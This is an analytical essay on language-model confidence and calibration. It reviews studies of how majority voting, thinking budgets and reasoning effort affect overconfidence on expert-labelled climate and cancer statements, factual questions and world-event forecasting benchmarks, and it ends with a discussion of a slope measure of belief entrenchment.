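The answers become almost perfectly repeatable, while mean accuracy stays at 50%. Someone who saw only that the answers had stopped changing might think the model had worked them out. If the experimenter reported each majority answer as certain, the Brier score would be 0.5, twice that of always answering 50%. Reporting the share of votes as the probability would be less harmful but still overconfident, because the favoured answer gets about 60% of the votes on both questions and is right on only one.

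Accuracy can also rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose a model is right in 90% of samples on half the questions and in 45% on the other half. Mean accuracy is 67.5% with one sample and 69.9% with a majority vote of five, because accuracy rises more on the easier questions than it falls on the harder ones. With 101 samples it falls to 58%, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. Whether more compute appears to help or harm therefore depends on which sample counts an experiment compares.

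Voting works best on questions with many possible answers, such as the numerical result of a mathematics problem. If a model gets the right answer in 40% of samples and its errors are spread over twelve other answers at 5% each, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be right. On a yes-or-no question, all the errors fall on the same answer, so with the same 40% accuracy the most common answer will almost always be wrong. Adding votes doesn't raise the accuracy of individual runs, but changing the runs themselves, such as by using longer reasoning, could.

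## Thinking budgets and overconfidence on expert-rated questions

A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers, so changing it can alter the reasoning within each run, which adding votes does not do. In *Don't Think Twice!*, Lacombe and colleagues varied this budget for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and concluded that longer reasoning makes the model overconfident. Several other studies found that reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates. The findings differ partly because these studies asked different questions and measured confidence in different ways.

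### The statements and their labels

The climate statements come from the UN climate panel's reports of 2021 and 2022, where sentences often end with a label such as "medium confidence". The label reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these sentences with an automated text search and set aside 300 as a test set. The model is given a sentence without its label and must choose low, medium, high or very high confidence.

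To measure overconfidence, the researchers convert the labels to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and compare the model's average score with the experts'. A model that chose "high" for every "medium" statement would be overconfident by one point.

The health set contains 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified since 1971. The agency labels each one carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, not classifiable or probably not carcinogenic. These labels fit a single scale less well than the climate labels do, because "not classifiable" means the evidence is inadequate, not that the substance is likely to be harmless.

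The model rates a statement it is given rather than its own answer, so the statement stays the same at every thinking budget. However, the model predicts a label and never gives its own probability that the statement is true.

### What happened as the budget grew

Lacombe and colleagues raised the thinking budget in steps from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On the health set, it rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% at 320 tokens. These percentages come from average label scores, so they aren't percentage points of probability. For scale, moving one label in five up by one step raises the average score by 0.2.

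On the climate statements, accuracy (the share of labels the model matched exactly) started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, and fell to 35.7% at 768. It slowly recovered beyond 8,192 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. On the health set, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and it was 62.2% at the maximum.

The early gain on the climate set is 10 statements out of 300, well within sampling error. The difference between the best and worst budgets is 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to sampling error, although picking the two extremes of a sweep exaggerates any difference. Both quoted increases in overconfidence happened within the first 2% of the budget range. They are evidence that a little reasoning raised the model's labels, but they don't establish that each further increase in the budget does more harm.

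The budget is also only a limit. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared requested budgets with the tokens models generated and found that larger requests led to longer reasoning, but not in proportion. A plot against tokens used could therefore have a different shape from one against tokens allowed.

### Expert confidence is not the truth

In this study, "overconfident" means more confident than the experts. If the experts' labels are cautious or out of date, a model that gives higher ratings could be closer to the truth. Suppose a 2021 report gives 100 statements medium confidence and later research strongly supports 85 of them. A model that rates all 100 "high" is a full step too confident by the 2021 labels, but it may describe the current evidence better. Lacombe and colleagues call the labels "a moving target". The problem may be worse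 for the health set, since an agency review from decades ago may predate most of the evidence on a substance.

However, the labels are the same at every budget, so their age can't explain why overconfidence grew with reasoning, unless longer reasoning makes the model draw on more recent evidence. The model's task is also to predict the experts' label, so it should still give the 2021 label even though the evidence has grown since then. At most, the age of the labels means that an answer can get the label wrong and still be a reasonable judgement about the climate.

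Matching the labels also depends on knowing how the panel usually words its statements, which a model can't work out by reasoning. A text classifier with 355 million parameters, trained on the other labelled sentences, matched 53.7% of the labels, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 48.7% by reasoning. Given all 300 statements at once, OpenAI's o3 wrote a keyword script that assigned "high" to sentences with "very likely" and "low" to those with "unlikely". The script matched 40.7%, compared with 36.2% for three people without climate expertise.

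Memory can also affect accuracy. In the 2023 study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo distinguished the labels about twice as well in the report published before its training data ended as in the two published afterwards. This suggests that the model had partly memorized the earlier report, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the reports cover different topics. If success depends mostly on recall and wording, flat or falling accuracy is weak evidence about computational uncertainty.

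A better reference would be a measured quantity, or an event that later happens or doesn't. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models 400 questions about measured statistics on health, personality, jobs and pay, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

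The models were badly overconfident even against measured values, but extra reasoning didn't make this worse. Across nine reasoning models, higher effort had no significant overall effect on accuracy or on how often the intervals contained the truth. The intervals widened somewhat relative to the estimates, so the models expressed less confidence. Some models answered more questions at higher effort, so answers at different effort levels aren't fully comparable. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to give a usable answer 88.8% of the time at low effort but always gave one at high effort.

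Web search improved results on the climate labels but worsened them here. In a small trial with four models, it more than doubled the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and increased that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. A search for a climate statement can find its label, but Hobor and colleagues had calculated their statistics from raw data so that the answers wouldn't appear word for word in published sources.

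### An early guess that supports itself

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a way that reasoning could cause overconfidence. A language model generates each token based on the text so far. If it settles on an answer early, the later text tends to support that answer, and this text then raises the model's confidence as if it were evidence.

Their "commitment model" has three stages.

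1. The model draws a first hypothesis, h₀, from the question alone.
2. It generates reasoning tokens, each of which depends on the question, h₀ and the earlier tokens.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence that depend on the whole text.

Let C be the share of reasoning tokens that support h₀. Stated confidence is g(C), where g is a nondecreasing function. The key assumption is that each new token is at least as likely to support h₀ as the one before, so the expected value of C never falls as the text gets longer. The proposition is that average confidence therefore never falls as reasoning continues, while accuracy doesn't change because the answer remains h₀.

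Suppose a model's first hypothesis is right 60% of the time, and the model's confidence in it rises from 70% to 90% as it reasons. Confidence then exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points at first and by 30 at the end.

A well-calibrated reasoner would account for how the text was produced. If wrong hypotheses lead to supportive text just as often as right ones, the text is no evidence, and confidence should stay at 60%. If supportive text follows 90% of right hypotheses and 60% of wrong ones, it raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. The mechanism therefore requires the model to overrate text it wrote itself.

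The proposition also assumes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, though Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes do. Because "never falls" includes staying the same, the proposition would hold even with no inflation.

The proof also has a gap. When g is linear, expected confidence can't fall unless the expected value of C does, but this isn't true of every nondecreasing g. Suppose each token independently supports h₀ with probability 0.6, and confidence is C². The expected value of C is then 0.6 for any number of tokens. After one token, C is 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so expected confidence is 0.6. After thousands of tokens, C is close to 0.6, so expected confidence has fallen to about 0.36.

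The experiment used 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered them in three runs under each of four prompts, then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Mean confidence in the table is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Reasoning the prompt asked for | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
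| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

The gap halved from the first row to the last, whereas the theory predicts it should grow. It widened only between the second and third rows, mainly because accuracy fell. Mean confidence started at 95%, so it had hardly any room to rise.

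Hiremath and Hiremath emphasize the last column, in which the error rises and then falls. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences. It can't be smaller than the overall gap, because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another cancel out in the gap but not in the calibration error. A set of answers with a gap of 49.3 points therefore can't have a calibration error of 4.4 points. The two columns can't describe the same answers, so the rise and fall in calibration error isn't usable evidence.

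Only 42% of the responses contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence. If the model tended to hedge in words when it was unsure, the remaining answers would look too confident.

Hiremath and Hiremath also point out that the model gave the same wrong answer to the A, B and C question with full confidence, both without reasoning and after brief reasoning. These were separate runs, so the text of one couldn't have influenced the other. The repeated error shows that the model is prone to this mistake, but not that its reasoning committed it to the mistake.

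### Studies in which reasoning helped

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 factual and mathematical questions. They forced the model to reason for longer, up to about 3,500 tokens, by adding "Wait". Between 100 and 500 tokens, accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

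The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.80. On the factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised it from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Reasoning rarely helped the model find a missing fact, but it made the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

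ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, not their level. If a model gets 63% of answers right and gives 95% confidence to those and 80% to the rest, its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1. But its mean confidence is about 89%, so it is overconfident by about 26 points.

Podolak and Verma also gave GPT-4o-mini only DeepSeek's reasoning text and asked it to predict DeepSeek's answer. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 against 0.85. This suggests that the useful information about uncertainty was in the text, as rival answers that DeepSeek had considered.

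Sampling ten short answers and measuring how much they varied also worked well, giving a ROC-AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for one chain of similar total length. But the single chain answered 55% of the questions correctly, while the most common of the ten short answers was right on only 37%.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Five of the counterparts were separately trained models. For the sixth reasoning model, Qwen3, the counterpart was the same model in non-thinking mode. The reasoning models had better confidence estimates on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. More accurate answers don't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the better Brier score, 0.251 against 0.269.

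Most of these comparisons are between differently trained models, and the one with Qwen3 only switches thinking on or off, so none of them shows the effect of a longer budget. Yoon and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they cut each chain of reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. Each longer text continued the shorter one, which avoids the noise between separate runs. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the chain got longer, while their accuracy changed little. The other models showed no consistent improvement.

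The researchers then edited the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to find out what caused the benefit. One edit removed the detours and rival answers and kept only the text that supported the final answer. On the harder set of factual questions, accuracy barely changed, from 49% to 50%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.241 to 0.320. With no reasoning, the Brier score was 0.365.

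This edit created one-sided text like that described by the commitment model, and the language model became more overconfident after reading it. This supports the theory's claim that models treat supportive text as evidence, but it also shows that this model's unedited reasoning was less one-sided than the theory assumes. Forcing the chains to continue with "Wait" brought no reliable further improvement, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

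*Reasoning about Uncertainty*, which has the most mixed results, compares low, medium and high reasoning effort for OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. Averaged over all the benchmarks, calibration improved with effort, although the paper's summary emphasizes growing overconfidence.

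### Confidence before and after reasoning

In most of these studies, the model rates its own answer, which can change as the budget grows, so a rise in confidence may be justified. Suppose a model gets a long multiplication right 10% of the time when it answers at once and 90% of the time when it works through the steps. It should state 10% confidence in the immediate answer and 90% in the worked one. The 80-point rise isn't overconfidence, because accuracy rose just as much.

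CALIBER, the training method from Finlay and colleagues, treats confidence before and after reasoning as two different probabilities, P(correct | question) and P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Before reasoning, 60% is the right confidence for every attempt. Reasoning may then reveal a contradiction in some attempts and produce a successful check in others. If the model can use these signs to sort the attempts into groups that are right 90% and 10% of the time, 62.5% of the attempts belong in the first group and 37.5% in the second. Average confidence is still 60%, but the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

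The first estimate is therefore trained on the average result of many attempts, and the second on the result of a single attempt. The choice of target matters more for the second estimate, because training it on the average would push the model toward 60% whether the attempt was good or bad. Training the first estimate on a single attempt's result would add noise, but 60% would still minimize the expected squared error.

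The method worked well on mathematics problems like those used in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its calibration error was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence estimate. Swapping the two targets lowered that model's error slightly, to 0.024, but raised the error of a 30-billion-parameter model from 0.022 to 0.087. On all three question sets outside the training material, the matched targets gave both models a lower calibration error than the swapped ones.

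On average, reasoning raised the smaller model's confidence on those outside questions by only about 5 points when the answer was right and lowered it by about 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. These small changes suggest that the model had formed most of its confidence before it began to reason.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Questions | How reasoning varied | Main measure | Effect of more reasoning |
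|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' confidence labels | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Average label score | More overconfident by 384 tokens |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | Low, medium or high effort | Share of intervals containing the truth | No significant change |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Four prompts | Confidence minus accuracy | Smaller gap overall |
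| Podolak and Verma | Facts and mathematics | Forced budgets up to about 3,500 tokens | ROC-AUC | Better separation of right and wrong |
| Yoon and colleagues | Facts | Chains cut at eleven points | Brier score and others | Steady improvement |
| *Reasoning about Uncertainty* | Five benchmarks | Low, medium or high effort | Calibration error | Better, flat or worse, by benchmark |

The choice of measure alone can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets half of them right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. After more reasoning, it gives the same answers, with 95% confidence in the right ones and 85% in the wrong ones. ROC-AUC rises from 0.5 to a perfect 1, but the model's overconfidence doubles from 20 to 40 points and its Brier score worsens from 0.29 to 0.36. Researchers who report only one of these measures can miss either the improvement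 in telling right answers from wrong ones or the increase in overconfidence.

The effect of more reasoning also depends on the type of question. When reasoning can lead to the right answer, as on many GPQA questions, accuracy can rise to match confidence that was too high. When the model lacks a fact, or doesn't know how the climate panel words its labels, accuracy can't rise much, so any added confidence is unjustified. This fits *Reasoning about Uncertainty* and the climate results, but it doesn't explain why confidence became more informative on Podolak and Verma's factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed.

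The size of the budget doesn't explain the conflict either. The climate labels became more overconfident between 0 and 384 tokens, and DeepSeek's confidence became more informative between 0 and 500.

A more promising explanation is what the model writes during those tokens. Podolak and Verma prompted DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence, consider what information it lacked and avoid overestimating, so more tokens meant more deliberate doubt. The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues also suggests that rival answers matter, but removing them shortened the text as well. A cleaner test would keep the number of tokens fixed and vary only whether the model has to argue for rival answers.

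## Reasoning effort in forecasts of world events

The outcomes of world events provide a clearer standard for scoring forecasts than experts' confidence labels do, but the effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. This is because a model that forecasts world events usually has a search tool, and a higher reasoning-effort setting can make it search more as well as think longer.

### A replay of three months of news

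*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that replays the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. An agent, meaning a language model with tools, starts on 24 December with 330 questions and an archive of 7.12 million dated articles, but no access to the live web. Each time the agent ends its day, the simulation moves to the next date, adds that day's articles and reveals the answers to any questions that have resolved. The agent can revise a forecast until the question resolves.

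The researchers generated the questions from Al Jazeera articles. One question is who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent gets no list of options, so it proposes up to five answers and gives each a probability. The probabilities may add up to less than 1.

The score for a question is

1 − Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where the sum covers the proposed answers and the right answer. Here pᵢ is the probability the agent gave to answer i (0 if it didn't propose it), and yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Higher is better. Full confidence in the right answer earns 1, making no forecast earns 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer earns −1. In the paper's example, a forecast for the Super Bowl gives 55% to the Seattle Seahawks, who won, 25% to the Chiefs and 10% to the 49ers. It scores 1 − 0.2025 − 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.725.

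A negative average score indicates serious overconfidence. Suppose an agent proposes one answer per question with probability p, and these answers are right with frequency f. Its expected score is 2fp − p², which is negative only if p is more than twice f. An agent that gives 60% to answers that are right 25% of the time averages −0.06. If it gave them 25%, it would average about +0.06.

### Five levels of effort

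Goel and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at all five of its effort settings, from no reasoning to "xhigh". Without reasoning, its probability score was far below zero, but its accuracy (how often its top answer was right) suffered much less, so the main problem at that setting was its probabilities. Turning reasoning on brought the largest gain, and further effort brought smaller gains up to the "high" setting. The model was no more accurate at xhigh than at high, and its probability score also levelled off at high. Goel and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that the models used many tokens to choose a probability, which fits the larger effect on the probability score than on accuracy.

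At xhigh reasoning effort, GPT 5.5's top answer was right on about 25% of the questions, the best result of the five models tested. It was still overconfident, giving a probability of at least 0.5 to 27.4% of its wrong final answers and at least 0.75 to 9.1% of them. These figures mean little until we compare them with the number of right answers, because a calibrated forecaster is also wrong on some of its 50% forecasts.

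GPT 5.5 got about 248 of the 330 answers wrong, including 23 to which it had given a probability of 75% or more and 45 to which it had given between 50% and 75%. A calibrated forecaster would have at least three right answers for each wrong one in the first group and at least one for each wrong one in the second. That makes at least 69 + 45 = 114 right answers, but GPT 5.5 had only about 82.

In another experiment, every agent started with the first-day forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, while Qwen barely improved. Every agent still scored below zero at the end, so they would have done better by withdrawing every forecast. They had received feedback that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed anchored to the forecasts they were given.

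This may be partly due to the prompt, which told agents not to predict again from scratch without specific new evidence. An agent that kept a bad forecast may have been following instructions. A test of whether models stick to their first opinion would need to drop that rule. Scores rose quickly on the 46 questions where every model revised its forecast, though these were probably also the questions with the clearest news.

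### More effort also brings more evidence

GPT 5.5 made many more tool calls at high effort than at the lower settings. Its gain could have come from thinking longer, reading more articles, or returning to each question more often over the three months, so the effort curve doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

Other runs in the same study show how much the evidence matters. All four used GPT 5.5 at xhigh.

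| How the agent got its evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Daily sessions, with new articles arriving | 24.8% |
| Daily sessions, with no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question separately, one day before it resolved, with free searching | 31.2% |
| Each question separately, one day before it resolved, with articles from a single search | About half of 31.2% |

Accuracy varied by a factor of two even though the effort setting never changed. If low effort leads an agent to stop after one or two searches, having less evidence could by itself make it look like a much worse forecaster.

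FutureSim's run without new articles comes closest to testing extra reasoning on fixed evidence, although the agent could still find old articles it had missed. The agent continued to revise its forecasts daily, and Goel and colleagues report that these updates kept raising its confidence. Its probability score eventually turned negative, so its forecasts sharpened without a matching gain in accuracy.

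In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared forecasting with and without tools (news search, an article reader and Python). They tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events, at several dates per event, and scored the forecasts on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Tools improved every model's score. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

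Python lets the models calculate as well as gather evidence, but the timing of the gains suggests that they came mostly from the evidence. Without tools, the models' average score stayed near 0.769 from the early to the late stage of an event. With tools, it improved from 0.670 to 0.606. Between one forecast date and the next, the score fell by an average of 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when the least had. Ye and colleagues didn't vary reasoning effort, so their results measure the importance of evidence but not the effect of more reasoning.

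Counting searches isn't enough to remove the confound. In Forecast-Dojo, a model's improvement over an event had a correlation of 0.74 with how much new evidence it recorded in its notes, but only 0.31 with its number of searches. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* tested GPT-5.4 at three effort levels on 90 Polymarket questions. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort, while an agent that breaks each question into factors and searches for evidence on those was comparatively stable. At medium and high effort, the second agent forecast more accurately than the ordinary one with substantially fewer searches. The steepness of an effort curve therefore depends partly on how the agent organizes its work.

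A simple solution is to collect the articles once and give the model the same file at every effort level. Aitchison and colleagues used this approach to compare crowds of different models, and it would also work for effort settings.

### The same background at every effort level

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) came close to this design. It has 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit in millions of ounces. For each question, the model gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

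They varied reasoning effort in what they call the background-context setting, where the prompt contains the question and some background information, and the model has no search tool. The text is therefore the same at every effort level, and the model can add only what it remembers or works out. However, the background may provide little evidence to reason about. In the paper's printed examples, it is a single sentence. The one for silver explains that a deficit arises when demand exceeds supply, which doesn't help much with estimating the size of the deficit.

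Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. It should be 90% here, and a lower figure means the model is overconfident. Width measures sharpness, since a narrower interval is a more definite forecast. A model could get perfect coverage with very wide intervals, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use an interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

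The silver deficit was 117.6 million ounces. An interval from 100 to 150 contains that figure and scores its log width, ln(150/100) ≈ 0.41. An interval from 130 to 150 has a log width of only 0.14, but it misses by ln(130/117.6) ≈ 0.10, so it scores about 2.15.

| Model | Coverage at low, medium and high effort | Interval score at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4%, 69.7%, 72.6% | 7.45, 7.05, 6.74 |
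| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9%, 71.4%, 72.7% | 8.35, 8.12, 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, not available, 65.0% | 8.62, not available, 8.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1%, 78.4%, 76.0% | 7.43, 6.97, 7.42 |

Opus 4.5 gained 7 percentage points of coverage. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each coverage figure is about 1.5 points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.1's coverage rose slightly at medium effort, then fell below its low-effort level at high effort. These changes could easily be sampling error, as could the coverage gains of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results are still better evidence about thought than FutureSim's curve, since none of these models could use extra effort to look anything up. By contrast, Hobor and colleagues found that effort had no significant overall effect on coverage for population statistics.

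Qin and Andriushchenko write that reasoning made Opus 4.5's intervals both better calibrated and sharper. The reported figures don't include the average interval width at each effort level, so they don't establish that the intervals became sharper. When a model's intervals are too narrow, widening them can improve both coverage and the interval score, because the score penalizes a miss 20 times as heavily as the same amount of width. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 widened their intervals when the prompt asked for a higher confidence level, and their interval scores improved. More reasoning may therefore have helped Opus 4.5 by making its forecasts less sharp.

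Stating the target coverage in the prompt can matter as much as the effort setting. In tests with search, telling GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to aim for 90% raised their coverage by about 7 points compared with giving no target. Opus 4.5 gained about as much from going from low to high effort. Some of that gain could likewise come from better judging how wide a 90% interval should be, without estimating the quantity any better.

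The search tests also show why experimenters should set the effort level themselves. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the agent used one round of searching and 65% when it used five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because agents search longer on harder questions. A plot of accuracy against the compute that models chose to use would make searching look harmful even when it helps.

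### Whether a plateau marks the limit

GPT 5.5 scored about the same in FutureSim at the top two effort settings. One explanation is that it had already extracted nearly everything about the future that could be learned from the news. The best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people, which raises the question of whether AI forecasting as a whole is also near the limit of what can be predicted from available information.

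The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison extrapolates from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Wilson found that the ten best Metaculus bots had roughly matched ten professionals as a team that summer, but that four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

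If the events themselves are too random to predict much better, AI should level off near this point. Daniel Reeves argues for such a limit using a 2010 study he published with Sharad Goel (not the Goel of FutureSim) and others. They found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues, measured by typical error. The football model used little more than home advantage and each team's win-loss record. If motivated traders can barely improve on that, perhaps most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

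In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond top humans at forecasting. He argues that the market's 3% advantage over the football model is larger than it looks, because by his conversion it was half as large as the benefit of knowing the teams' records at all. Sports games are also unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, for example through salary caps.

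The 2010 study had already addressed the point about even matches by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, which made up 37% of the total. In these games, the better-performing market's typical error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still only about 4%.

Alexander's stronger evidence comes from other kinds of questions. In the football data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat the base rate by 0.13. The limit for football therefore doesn't carry over to world politics, but the 0.13 measures only what people have already achieved, not how much more improvement is possible.

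Alexander estimates the remaining room for improvement from analogies, such as the lead that chess engines have gained over human champions. By these estimates, when a market gives 50% to events that later happen, the best possible AI would give them 54% to 62% on average. If the AI's forecasts are calibrated and half of all events priced at 50% happen, its Brier score on all events at that price would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. The analogies are loose, as Alexander acknowledges, and much of the arithmetic is rough.

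Alexander also suggests that the limit varies by question. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough may be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, most of today's uncertainty about that question is computational, unlike most of the uncertainty about a football game.

Agreement between the best human and AI forecasters wouldn't settle the dispute, because they can make the same errors. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics before the year ended, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a correctable mistake, though a single miss at 5% proves little.

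### Why one model's plateau cannot locate the limit

For yes-or-no questions, a short identity shows what a plateau leaves unknown. Let P be the calibrated probability that unlimited thought about the available evidence would give, and let q be the model's forecast from the same evidence. The expected Brier score is then

E[P(1−P)] + E[(q−P)²].

The first term is the empirical uncertainty, and the second is the model's own error. An experimenter observes only the sum.

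Suppose a model says 50% on every question at every effort level, and its Brier score stays at 0.25. If the events are like coin tosses, P is 0.5 and the model's error is zero. But if P is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest, the same score consists of 0.09 of empirical uncertainty and 0.16 of error. The curve is flat at 0.25 in both cases, so the plateau can't show that 0.25 is the lowest achievable score. If a second model scored 0.15 with the same evidence, the lowest achievable score would be at most 0.15, apart from sampling error.

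Similar scores across several models are also not conclusive evidence of a limit on accuracy. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions without search or background information. The models' Brier scores all fell between 0.183 and 0.192, and newer or larger versions did not score significantly better. The models had only the questions and their memory, so missing information must account for part of their error. Li and colleagues say that the gap between these scores and the best achievable score is unknown.

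In FutureSim, the plateau was below what GPT 5.5 could achieve. The model ended the simulation with 24.8% accuracy at xhigh reasoning effort, but reached 31.2% at the same effort when it considered each question separately. In both cases it could search the news up to the day before the question resolved. Its probability score improved little because it still spread its probabilities poorly among possible answers.

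GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than the earlier GPT-5.5 on the same questions in Forecast-Dojo, scoring 0.650 without tools and 0.554 with them, compared with 0.698 and 0.564 (lower is better). The difference was larger without tools, when neither model could look anything up, although the newer model may remember more recent events. Polymarket's prices scored 0.498, better than any of the 12 models, but its traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive.

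## Whether reasoning revises a first forecast or entrenches it

When a model uses more tokens on a question, it may revise its first forecast or produce more arguments for it. He et al. call the second behavior belief entrenchment, and their Martingale Score is designed to detect it without using any question's outcome.

### The slope and what it means

The score comes from a regression. For each question, take the first probability b₁ and a later probability b₂, and fit the line

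b₂ − b₁ = β₀ + β₁ · b₁ + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it is zero for a forecaster that satisfies the martingale property. A positive slope means that forecasts that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model strengthens its first opinions. A negative slope means the reverse, so the model retreats from them. The slope does not measure a shift that all forecasts share. If every forecast rises by ten points, the direction of the change is perfectly predictable, but it appears only in β₀.

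Suppose a forecaster gives 100 statements a probability of 0.7 and another 100 a probability of 0.3, and both groups are calibrated. The table shows two ways these forecasts could sharpen. The second row assumes the later forecasts are calibrated too.

| Changes | The 0.7 group | The 0.3 group | Slope | Brier score (0.21 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | All move to 0.9 | All move to 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
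| Unpredictable | 75 move to 0.9, 25 to 0.1 | 25 move to 0.9, 75 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both versions end with 100 statements at 0.9 and 100 at 0.1, so they are equally sharp. In the first, anyone could have predicted every change from the starting value. In the second, the average change in each group is zero.

### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from Metaculus, Polymarket, r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions) and a machine-learning conference, where the model had to decide whether to accept a paper after reading its reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. The slopes measure the change from one step to the next. Each cell in the table averages 18 slopes,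 one for each combination of model and prompt.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Self-debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 0.143 |

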